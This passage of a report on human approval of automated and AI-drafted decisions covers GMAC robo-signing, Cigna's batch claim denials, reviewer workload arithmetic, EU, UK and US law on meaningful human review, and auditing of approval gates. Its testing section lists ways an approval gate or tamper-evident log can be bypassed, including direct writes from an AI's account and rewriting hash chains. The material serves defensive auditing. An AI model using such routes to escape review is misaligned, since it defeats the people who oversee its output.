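Stephan estimated that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, and accepted that the number may have been around 10,000 in December 2009. At 400 a day, he would have had 72 seconds for each if he did nothing else for eight hours. He testified that he checked the affidavits against the company's loan database before signing. According to ProPublica's guide to the testimony, *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*, neither he nor his team verified that the information was accurate. In 72 seconds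 he might have compared a balance with a figure on a screen, but he could hardly have read the whole document. The Bradbury affidavit had four attachments, including the mortgage and the letter demanding payment.

The affidavit also stated that the loan records were under Stephan's custody and control. But he had no part in recording payments and did not know how the company kept the data accurate. He knew that judges relied on what he signed, but his training for the job had lasted three days and included no written materials.

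The notary should have been a second safeguard, because the person making a sworn statement has to sign it in front of one. Stephan signed without a notary present, and his team had the documents notarised afterwards. He kept no log of what he signed, but the notaries logged what they notarised. GMAC therefore had a record of a second approval for each affidavit, although the notary had not seen him sign and neither approval showed that anyone had checked the debt.

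The Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* names J.P. Morgan Chase and Wells Fargo, along with GMAC, among the companies whose employees or agents gave testimony that raised such concerns. In testimony quoted by ProPublica, Beth Ann Cottrell of Chase said she had no personal knowledge of what she was signing, but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". Stephan's staff similarly left the figures to the lawyers.

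National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer* (2010) reported that GMAC announced in September 2010 that it was suspending foreclosure actions in 23 states. Other lenders faced possible challenges too. According to ABA Journal's *Ally Employee’s Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges*, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had also used GMAC, by then renamed Ally, to service their loans. Many of the affidavits may have been correct, but judges couldn't use the signatures to tell which ones, because the incorrect ones would have been signed too.

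### Cigna's batch denials

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, based on the health insurer's internal records and interviews with former employees. The article describes a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which it will cover them. Software compares claims with the list and sends those that don't match to Cigna's medical directors, who are doctors, for denial.

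According to former employees, the medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who said 50 claims took 10 seconds. The records showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in those two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average pace. Every month, the medical directors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

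The low cost of approval also changed which claims Cigna denied. An ordinary medical denial needed review by a nurse and then a doctor, and could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. Batch signing made it worthwhile to deny them. Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list after its staff estimated in 2014 that this would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year of claims it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial.

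Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5% would. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency as not medically necessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although his doctor had used the test to find one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and ruled that the test had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. When so few patients are expected to appeal, the number of successful appeals is a poor measure of how many denials were wrong.

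Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said PxDx was meant to pay claims for routine screenings faster, and that the review took place after treatment, so patients didn't lose care. In a later statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, Cigna said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

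Cigna gave a fuller defence in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarised their positions. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no alternative. It said that medical directors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and approved the denial only if they agreed with it.

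Much of the dispute is about whether the doctor was there to confirm that a code didn't match a list or to judge whether this patient needed this test. Software could compare the codes reliably, and a doctor who repeated the comparison would add little. Judging whether the patient needed the test could depend on the medical record, as it did for van Terheyden, but Cigna's own description of the review doesn't mention that record.

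Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue. He rejected a reading of the plans under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He had to treat the patients' allegations as true at this stage, so he did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had failed to review claims.

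Cigna won on other points. Drozd dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also found that three of the six patients could not challenge PxDx because Cigna had provided evidence that their claims never went through it, and they had no evidence to the contrary. A fourth patient left the case in August 2026, under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026).

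The two remaining patients want to represent everyone in a similar position, which requires the court's permission. By late August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed deadlines of 29 October 2026 for the patients' request and 11 January 2027 for Cigna's response. The existing schedule put the trial on 30 November 2027. A second proposed class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

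Without modern AI, GMAC and Cigna both produced drafts faster than people could review them. GMAC used law firms, printers and rubber stamps, and Cigna used a list that it began building more than a decade before the report. At both companies, every item carried the signature of a qualified or authorised person.

### How much time each item gets

A reviewer who has four hours to check a batch of 60, 600, or 12,000 items can spend an average of 240, 24, or 1.2 seconds per item, respectively.

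The reviewer spends some of that time opening the item and finding the relevant evidence. Suppose this takes 20 seconds, 5% of the drafts are wrong, and the reviewer finds errors at the rate in Lijo's formula, with his illustrative average of five minutes per error.

| Items in four hours | Time per item | Time left to read | Catch rate | Wrong drafts | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 240 seconds | 220 seconds | 52% | 3 | 1.4 |
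| 600 | 24 seconds | 4 seconds | 1.3% | 30 | 29.6 |
| 12,000 | 1.2 seconds | None | 0% | 600 | 600 |

The 20 seconds to open an item is an assumption, but the result doesn't depend on it. If opening an item took no time, the catch rates would be 55%, 7.7% and 0.4%, and 598 of the 600 errors in the largest batch would still go uncaught.

A reviewer with 600 items would do better to choose 60 at random, read them properly and leave the other 540 as drafts. She would catch an average of 1.6 errors instead of 0.4, and the organisation would know which items nobody had reviewed.

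Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 denials over two months, or 100 hours in total. At 240 seconds each, the denials would have taken 20,000 hours, equivalent to about 60 doctors working full time for those two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial manually would mean hiring many more medical directors.

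### When drafts arrive faster than people can review them

A manager can see this problem coming by calculating *reviewer utilisation*, the share of reviewers' available time that the incoming work would fill:

reviewer utilisation = arrival rate × review time ÷ number of reviewers

If 12 drafts arrive per hour and each takes one reviewer four minutes, utilisation is 80% (12 × 4 ÷ 60). Above 100%, the backlog grows until drafts arrive more slowly or stop. At 18 drafts per hour, the reviewer falls behind by three an hour and has 24 waiting after an eight-hour day.

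Delays become serious well before the reviewer is busy 100% of the time, because several drafts may arrive at once and the reviewer needs spare time later to catch up. The table uses the simplest standard queue model, which assumes one reviewer, random arrivals and review times that average four minutes but vary widely.

| Drafts per hour | Utilisation | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
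| 7.5 | 50% | 4 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 16 minutes |
| 13.5 | 90% | 36 minutes |
| 14.25 | 95% | 76 minutes |

A reviewer can also shorten the queue by reading less. At 14.25 drafts per hour, cutting the average review from four minutes to three reduces the wait from 76 minutes to about 7. Under Lijo's formula, this time without the 20 seconds for opening, the catch rate falls from 55% to 45%. A manager who tracks only the queue will miss this drop.

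For the same reason, managers should calculate utilisation from the time a proper review takes rather than the time reviewers currently spend. If reviewers speed up whenever the queue grows, utilisation based on their actual times will stay below 100% no matter how many drafts arrive.

AI can increase the number of drafts awaiting approval without giving reviewers more time. Suppose five investigators at a bank each write four suspicious-activity reports a day, and a compliance officer spends 15 minutes reviewing each one, for a total of five hours. With AI, the investigators can draft 80 reports a day. Reviewing them all properly would take the officer 20 hours, but she can review only 32 in an eight-hour day. Drafting four times as fast therefore increases the number of properly reviewed reports by only 60%. If the bank expects her to approve all 80 in the original five hours, she has 3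 minutes and 45 seconds for each.

For AI scribes, the number of notes depends mainly on the number of patients, so shrinking review time is the greater risk. Preston and colleagues point out that hospitals introduce scribes promising to save time, which can create an expectation, even an unspoken one, that doctors will check the notes quickly. If a hospital also uses the time saved to book more patients, its doctors will have more notes to check and less time for each.

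### Limits on what people can approve

A limit on batch size reduces the damage from one careless click by capping how many unread notes can be released at once. But the limit doesn't give reviewers time to read them. At the pace the former Cigna doctor described, a limit of ten per signature would have meant five clicks instead of one for 50 denials.

A daily limit on approvals per reviewer is more useful. If a proper review takes four minutes and a reviewer has four hours, the limit should be 60 items, and any further items should stay in draft until the next day or go to a colleague. The case for a limit rests mostly on this arithmetic. The limit gives reviewers enough time to review carefully, but it doesn't stop them from approving all 60 items in a minute.

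A company could also allow batch approval only for identical, low-risk items, such as monthly rent entries with the same landlord and amount as last month. Figures from Bindschaedler and colleagues' reuse test imply that human reviewers had decided differently in nearly a third of repeated translations but only about 4% of repeated code changes. A company should therefore check whether its reviewers treat a type of item consistently before batching it.

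Items approved as a batch also need to rest on the same evidence. Two loan refusals can be worded identically even though the applicants' files differ, and two patients can have the same mismatch on Cigna's list for different medical reasons. Batch approval is even riskier for text from a language model, because the model can make a different mistake in each draft. A doctor can examine a fixed rule once and know how it will treat every claim, but reading ten drafts is weaker evidence about the rest.

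Software can also block approval of any item the reviewer hasn't opened. This would end select-all signing of unread notes, and would have prevented the batch denials that ProPublica described. It would not have helped with the foreclosure affidavits, because a reviewer can open a document without reading it, and Stephan had each affidavit in front of him when he signed it.

### Forced delays and protected time

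Some designers go further and disable the "Approve" button for a few seconds after an item opens. Forcing slower responses didn't help in Wolfe's search experiments. A reviewer can also spend the delay answering email, or open ten items in separate tabs so that the timers run at once.

A delay also holds every item for the same time, however simple the item is. If the reviewer has 240 minutes for 600 items and opens them one at a time, a 20-second delay on each takes up 200 minutes. If she reads during the delays, she has only 40 minutes left for the items that need a longer look. If she doesn't read during them, the log still records at least 20 seconds on each item, which makes review time less useful to an auditor.

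Protected time is part of the working day that the organisation sets aside for review, with nothing else scheduled. A clinic could leave five minutes after each visit for the doctor to check the note while she still remembers the conversation. This would also remove the competing tasks that make people worse at monitoring machines. Preston and colleagues argue that hospitals relying on review should decide when it happens, how long it lasts and what information the doctor can use. They base this on research on work design and did not test protected time, so we can't tell from their work how many more errors doctors would catch.

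A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and spends five minutes checking each note needs 100 minutes for review, which may be more than the AI scribe saves. Preston and colleagues suggest that having the scribe write a full draft for the doctor to check later needn't be the standard design. In some settings, the scribe could help the doctor organise and recall information while she writes the important judgements herself, so she would have less unfamiliar text to check.

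### When the queue is full

If the reviewers still can't keep up, the software can stop the AI from producing more drafts once the queue reaches a set length. In the bank example, it could stop at 32 reports a day. This keeps the backlog from growing and removes one reason to rush. It also shows managers that there are too few reviewers, which they might otherwise learn only from an error.

A limit on the review queue is safe only if the organisation has decided in advance what happens to the work beyond it, because work keeps arriving after the AI is stopped. A clinic that switches off its scribe at 3 p.m. needs doctors who have time to write their own notes. At a bank, loan applicants have to wait, and suspicious-activity reports are still due by their legal deadline.

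For some decisions, the default when no one has time to review can be the outcome that does less harm to the person affected. Before PxDx, Cigna paid many small claims because reviewing them cost more than the bill. An insurer could likewise pay any claim below a set amount when no doctor has time to review it. The cost of these payments would give the insurer a reason to employ enough reviewers.

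## What the law counts as human review

Whether a quick approval legally counts as human review depends on the country, the industry and the type of decision. European data protection law distinguishes decisions in which a person took a real part from decisions left to software. Rules for AI products concern whether users can understand and overrule the output. Several US states reserve some insurance decisions for doctors. Financial supervisors look mainly at how a firm manages its models as a whole.

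### Decisions left to software

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

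In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice considered how broadly the article applies. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

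The court ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants might get no explanation of their score. The agency wouldn't have to explain it, because it had made no decision, and the lender generally couldn't, even if it had to. The ruling relies on the German court's description of lending practice, in which a poor score almost always led to a refusal (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

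After this judgment, an approval gate at the lender doesn't settle whether a decision was automated. If loan officers nearly always follow a low score, the score can count as the automated decision even though the software required an officer's approval. But the court didn't say how "strongly" a lender must rely on the score for this to apply. Its reasoning also fits a bank's in-house model less well, because the bank can explain its own scores. Frequent agreement also doesn't prove that officers defer to the score, since careful officers would rarely overrule an accurate one.

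The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. EU law prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, but a British lender can now generally make them if it informs applicants and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain more restricted.

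The same Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An approval button that everyone presses by reflex would provide that opportunity, but would not necessarily amount to the meaningful involvement required of hospitals and banks.

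The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, explains the standard in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision before it takes effect, while they can still change it
- have the authority and discretion to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

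These criteria apply to every decision about a person, so spot checks do not meet them. Having a person design the system or enter the data does not meet them either. The ICO also expects a record of how the reviewer was involved, which an electronic signature alone does not provide.

Some automatic refusals fall outside the rules because the software makes no judgement of its own. In the ICO's example, a business decides which payment cards it accepts, and its system refuses the others. *What is ADM?* (2026), another part of the ICO's guidance, counts a hospital's automated triage as an automated decision if no one is meaningfully involved, but usually does not count an AI summary of a meeting. An AI scribe's clinic note is closer to the summary, so these rules will probably do little to protect a patient from an invented aspirin instruction.

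Many organisations seem to misjudge whether their processes include meaningful human involvement. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, many employers told the ICO that their recruitment software only supported human decisions, but the regulator's evidence suggested that humans were often not meaningfully involved. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply the standard inconsistently. The details of the standard could still change. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* expected final guidance later in 2026, with a statutory code of practice to follow, and ministers can define meaningful involvement further by regulation.

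### Software that users can understand and overrule

The EU's AI Act regulates human review partly through product design. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

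Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy, since training didn't prevent the bias among the doctors in the ChatGPT-4o trial. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce and that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a company that sells loan software can't control how many applications a bank expects each officer to clear in an hour.

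The bank has its own duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, but the article sets no minimum. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody specifies who this person is or how to enforce the requirement. The first complaint is a little unfair because Article 26 does describe the person, but a regulator would have trouble proving that a particular reviewer had too little support.

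Article 14 requires two people to separately verify a result only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as images of their faces. It has no such rule for credit or medical decisions.

As of December 2026, lenders and hospitals don't have to comply with these articles. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of uses that, according to the National Law Review, includes credit assessment. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

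Systems already in use by then are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank that starts using a credit model in November 2027 could therefore keep it exempt from Article 14 for years. How long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether regulators treat a routine model update as a significant change.

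In the United States, the FDA's independent-review criterion for decision-support software also concerns design. If a program fails the criterion, the FDA can regulate it as a medical device. The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), and issued the current version on 29 January, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

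According to the National Law Review, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended users and patients, list the medical information the software needs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. The software should also show the clinician the relevant facts about the patient, including what is unknown. These recommendations are more concrete than Article 14, and an engineer can check most of them by looking at the product.

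Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that software for time-critical decisions may fail the FDA's independent-review criterion, because the clinician may be unable to examine the basis for a recommendation. The FDA hasn't defined "time-critical". An urgent warning about a deteriorating patient would be a natural example. A routine note that a doctor has 30 seconds to check probably wouldn't count, since the rush comes from the clinic's schedule, not the software's intended use.

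Developers previously had to offer a list of options to keep their software outside device regulation. According to Hooper Lundy, the FDA will no longer enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria. This spares doctors from reading irrelevant alternatives, but also gives them less reason to stop and compare options.

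### Decisions reserved for a doctor

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so, and they must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

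SB 1120 goes further than Article 14 or the FDA's guidance by listing what the reviewer must consider. A doctor who has the authority and training to reject a denial, but doesn't look at the patient's history, hasn't met the requirement. Denials made in 1.2 seconds each, as ProPublica reported at Cigna, would be hard to defend under SB 1120.

SB 1120 also deliberately lets software approve care without a doctor, but requires a doctor's review for denials, where a mistake would hurt the patient. The gate at Sapphire Capital Partners instead guards against mistaken approvals, which cost the fund money.

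Other states have adopted similar laws with different wording.

| State law | What it requires | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 815 | Software may not make a decision against the patient, even partly | September 2025 |
| Maryland HB 820 | AI may not deny, delay or modify care | October 2025 |
| Nebraska LB 77 | AI may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care as medically unnecessary | January 2026 |
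| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director must review each medical-necessity denial individually and use independent judgement | July 2026 |

If a doctor approves an AI-drafted denial without reading the file, an insurer in Nebraska could argue that the AI was not the sole basis for the denial because a doctor agreed with it. Arizona's wording leaves less room for that argument, because the medical director must review each denial and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. An investigator would still need evidence of what the director did.

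These laws also leave out many patients. Most Americans with health coverage through work are in plans where the employer pays the medical bills itself, and federal law generally prevents states from regulating those plans.

### What financial supervisors expect

No general US federal rule requires a person to approve each credit decision. Regulation B gives refused applicants a right to reasons but not to a human reviewer. Bank supervisors have focused on the model rather than individual decisions. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who are independent enough to object and influential enough to get changes made. A bank could meet that expectation by testing its credit model thoroughly, even if nobody reviewed individual refusals.

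British supervisors also emphasise responsibility for the whole system. Since May 2024, the PRA has expected banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements to name a senior manager with overall responsibility for model risk. The FCA wants firms to test human review as part of the AI system. QA Financial's *BoE moves to test AI risks* quotes the FCA's definition of an AI system, which covers "governance and human in the loop considerations" as well as the model. (*Human in the loop* is the industry's usual term for a person who approves or corrects AI output.) Under that definition, testing only the model's accuracy would be incomplete.

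Hong Kong's banking regulator has been more prescriptive about customer-facing generative AI, telling banks in 2024 to keep a person in control of decisions during the early stages of use.

The most detailed international document is *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation report published in June 2026 by the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The FSB coordinates the work of national financial authorities, but its recommendations aren't binding. The report distinguishes nominal oversight from meaningful oversight, in which people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Including incentive is useful because a reviewer can have full authority to reject drafts and still lose a bonus for working slowly.

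The FSB suggests rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions, tracking how often they override the AI, and checking whether their oversight is effective. For AI agents, it recommends investigating reviewers who always approve the agent's recommendations unchanged. It also proposes human approval or dual authorisation for agents' payments above a set value.

The FSB considers human approval of every decision suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, such as for a health insurance claim. In another form of oversight it describes, people intervene periodically or only when something looks wrong, such as when the AI has low confidence in its output. A British lender could use the second form for loan applications and follow the FSB's recommendations, but refusals that nobody checked would still be automated decisions under the ICO's draft guidance. The lender would have to give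 those applicants the legal safeguards.

### A loan refusal approved in five seconds

Suppose a credit agency gives an applicant a low score, and a lender's software drafts a refusal that cites a debt she has already repaid. A loan officer opens the draft and approves it five seconds later. Lijo's formula, with his illustrative average of five minutes to find an error, gives the officer about a 2% chance of noticing the mistake. The approval met the software's requirement, but whether it counts as human review in law depends on the legal test applied.

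| Test | Likely result for this refusal |
|---|---|
| Was the decision automated? (EU) | If the lender relies heavily on the agency's scores, the score was itself an automated decision, however long the officer took |
| Was the decision automated? (UK) | Probably, because five seconds is too short to consider the applicant's data, unless the refusal followed from a simple rule that people had set |
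| Could the officer understand and overrule the output? | Possibly, if the screen explained the score and had a working "Reject" button. The AI Act's requirements don't apply yet, and the FDA's guidance doesn't cover loans |
| Did a qualified person have to decide? | No, because the state laws on insurance denials don't cover loans |
| Would a financial supervisor object? | Probably not to one quick approval, but a pattern of them would suggest that the lender's oversight was nominal |

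Article 26, the second half of the AI Act's test, would matter most to a lender in 2028. The lender's software could have every feature Article 14 requires while its officers still approved each refusal in five seconds. A regulator would then have to examine the lender's staffing and targets under Article 26. The case would be simpler if an insurer in California refused treatment this way, because a doctor could hardly consider a patient's medical history in five seconds.

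A five-second approval does not prove a violation under any of these rules. The officer might have studied the file earlier in another window, or the application might have failed an obvious requirement, such as a minimum age. The lender would need evidence of either explanation beyond the approval itself.

### The dispute over whether these rules work

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, made the best-known case against requiring human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. He concluded that the policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms, because a person's presence makes an algorithm seem safe to use and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame for its mistakes.

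The experiments on automation bias and habitual approval support much of the first claim, but they don't show that people can never review AI output. Green's claim is strongest where reviewers face long queues of similar drafts.

TechDispatch (2025), the EDPS's briefing on human oversight, lists as mistaken the assumption that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises the system. Data protection law gives organisations a motive to make this assumption, because its rules for automated decisions don't apply to those with meaningful human involvement, and adding an approval button costs a lender far less than fixing a bad model.

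Green proposed that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm before adopting it. The agency would also need evidence that people can do the oversight it plans, and the public could review the proposal. A hospital could apply this principle by running a pilot to measure how often its doctors catch errors in the AI's output before it relied on their signatures.

Doubts about human review have since reached financial supervisors. In February, *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that industry participants had told the Bank of England that established controls were under strain as AI moved into core processes. Firms have an interest in saying this, because reviewers are expensive. Officials have less to gain, but in May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives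 at the Bank and the FSB had also questioned the human-in-the-loop approach and suggested that overall accountability mattered more.

This isn't an argument for removing people. The FSB's report, published three weeks later, still includes human approval of every decision as an option, and under it, firms and individuals remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring. Like Green, the officials would put more of the burden on the institution and less on the person who clicks to approve.

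Defenders of approval rules reply that a named approver gives courts and customers someone to question. The foreclosure affidavits are good evidence for this. Jeffrey Stephan's signature did nothing to verify the debt, but because his name was on the document, a lawyer could question him under oath and expose how GMAC produced it. An automated system with no named approver might have been harder to investigate.

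But the person who signs may have little control over the process. Stephan, for example, didn't decide how many affidavits arrived each day. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", because the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Naming a senior manager as well, as the PRA expects for model risk, gives responsibility to someone who can change staffing and targets.

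Defenders also argue that human involvement gives people a route of appeal. The FSB lists the chance to appeal an AI-enabled loan refusal as a form of oversight, and an appeal can bring in evidence the first reviewer lacked, such as proof that the applicant repaid a debt. But under both the GDPR and the new UK law, the specific rights to human intervention and to contest a decision apply only to solely automated decisions. If the loan officer's involvement counts as meaningful, the applicant loses those rights and must rely on the lender's complaints process or other law. Lawmakers could remove this conflict by giving people the same right to contest any significant refusal, whether or not a person approved it.

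## Testing and auditing the approval step

An organisation that has to defend its approvals to a regulator or a court needs evidence that nothing can enter the record without approval and that reviewers catch the errors in drafts. An engineer can test the software directly, but an auditor has to estimate from a sample what share of errors reviewers catch.

### Attempting unapproved writes

The simplest way to test a gate is to attempt writes that it should block. An engineer creates a fictional patient or loan applicant, submits the writes, and then checks the record itself, because an error message doesn't prove that a write failed.

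| Attempted write | Expected result |
|---|---|
| No approval | Blocked |
| An approval that has expired, or that the approver has withdrawn | Blocked |
| Approval by someone without authority, such as a loan officer's approval of a mortgage refusal | Blocked |
| A valid approval with a changed dose, amount or patient identifier | Blocked |
| Two requests at the same moment that use one approval | One accepted |
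| A direct write from the AI's own account | Blocked |
| A correct draft with a valid approval | Accepted |

The last test is necessary because a gate that blocked everything would pass most of the others. Wu and colleagues faced a similar problem with ClinGuard, their system for hospital referrals and discharges. They introduced five kinds of fault into an AI agent's proposals, such as an invented policy number or out-of-date patient data. They counted a fault as intercepted only if the right check fired on the altered proposal and did not fire on the original.

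By this measure, ClinGuard intercepted 91.1% of 1,000 faults in invented patient records and 87.4% of 500 in past hospital records. Nearly all the faults it missed in the invented records involved a missing prerequisite. A required form was already absent from the original records, so the check often fired on both the original and altered versions. Partly for the same reason, no proposal in the tests reached approval, so the tests can't show that ClinGuard lets a correct one through.

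Wu and colleagues also point out that they derived the faults from ClinGuard's own rules. Designers have usually guarded against the faults they can think of, so a hospital should also test faults from its incident reports and ask an outsider to devise others.

A single successful unapproved write proves that the gate has a hole. Blocked attempts prove only that the routes tested are closed in the current version, so engineers should repeat the whole set of tests after any change to the gate, the record system or the AI's permissions.

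### Checking accounts and matching entries to approvals

Attack tests cover only the routes someone thought of. To find the others, an auditor lists every account that can change official entries or grant permissions, along with every service that has the record system make changes on its behalf. For each account, the auditor finds out who controls it, why it needs access and when it last wrote something. The database's log of recent writes may reveal accounts missing from the list.

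*Reconciliation*, the matching of two sets of records, can reveal a bypass after it has happened. The auditor has to start from the system of record, because a write that bypassed the gate leaves no entry in the approval ledger. Suppose a hospital filed 8,000 notes last month. Software matches 6,500 of them to approvals of AI drafts by comparing hashes, and another 1,480 to sessions in which clinicians typed their own notes. The other 20 match neither, and someone has to explain each one.

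| Mismatch | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| An entry without an approval | A program wrote to the record directly |
| An entry that differs from the approved text | Someone changed it after approval |
| Two entries for one approval | A retry posted the same item twice |
| An approval without an entry | The write failed, or someone deleted the entry |

Text that a doctor pasted from an outside scribe will look like typed text. If the hospital can get the scribe's drafts, it can search its notes for long passages that match them. Otherwise, reconciliation will miss the pasted text.

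### What a log entry has to contain

An auditor investigating an aspirin instruction a year later needs to know what the AI wrote, what the doctor saw and what the doctor changed. The table compares these needs with the record format Wu and colleagues published for ClinGuard in 2026.

| Item | Why the auditor needs it | In ClinGuard's format |
|---|---|---|
| The original draft | To separate the AI's errors from the reviewer's | A hash of the agent's proposal |
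| The evidence | To judge whether the reviewer could have found the error | Links to the chart data and guidelines, with a hash of the data |
| Model version | To find other drafts from the same model | A reference to a document that describes the model |
| Policy version | To apply the rules that were in force | The identifier, version and result of each rule |
| Edits | To compare the draft with the approved text | No separate field for a reviewer's edits |
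| Approver | To establish who decided and with what authority | The role and status of each required sign-off |
| Times | To order the events and measure review time | Times for the trigger, the data, the sign-off and the log entry |

ClinGuard's format records more about the software's decision than about the human review. It includes the alternatives the system rejected and a fingerprint of the exact program that checked the proposal. In the published example, the sign-off contains only a role, a status and a time. It does not record the reviewer's name, any edits or when the reviewer opened the proposal. A hospital using the format could prove which rules ClinGuard applied, but would need more fields to investigate the review.

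A log of what the software retrieved may also include evidence the reviewer never saw because it was off the screen. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore store the version of the program that displayed the evidence, so that an auditor can rebuild the screen. Even then, the log can't include anything the reviewer consulted elsewhere, such as a paper file or a colleague.

Links are weaker evidence than copies. The fund-management software that Tang and Carson describe stores the titles and addresses of the web pages it used in its first screening of applications, but not their text. If a page has since changed, an auditor can't recover what the AI read. Copying clinical evidence raises a privacy problem, because a hospital that keeps recordings for auditors holds private conversations for longer. The hospital could keep recordings of only a random sample of visits, with the patients' agreement.

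### Logs that reveal tampering

A log is poor evidence if the people under investigation can edit it. In a *hash chain*, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If an administrator changes the approval time in entry 500, its hash no longer matches the hash stored in entry 501. Changing entry 501 to match breaks the link with entry 502, and so on to the end of the log. In Wu and colleagues' tests, software verified 100,000 chained entries in about two thirds of a second.

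An administrator who controls the whole log can still alter an entry and recalculate every later hash, or delete the last ten entries and leave a shorter chain that looks intact. ClinGuard's design counters this with a digital signature on each entry, storage that doesn't allow overwriting, and a read-only copy for the hospital's oversight staff. It also sends the latest hash to an outside party at intervals. If it does this every midnight, an administrator at noon could delete entries made since midnight without contradicting the outside party's copy, but not earlier ones.

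Tang and Carson's system has none of this cryptographic protection. Its application only adds records, but someone with direct access to the database could alter existing ones undetected. Even a perfect chain protects only what the software wrote. It can't reveal an event the software never logged or an entry that was false from the start.

### US rules for electronic records

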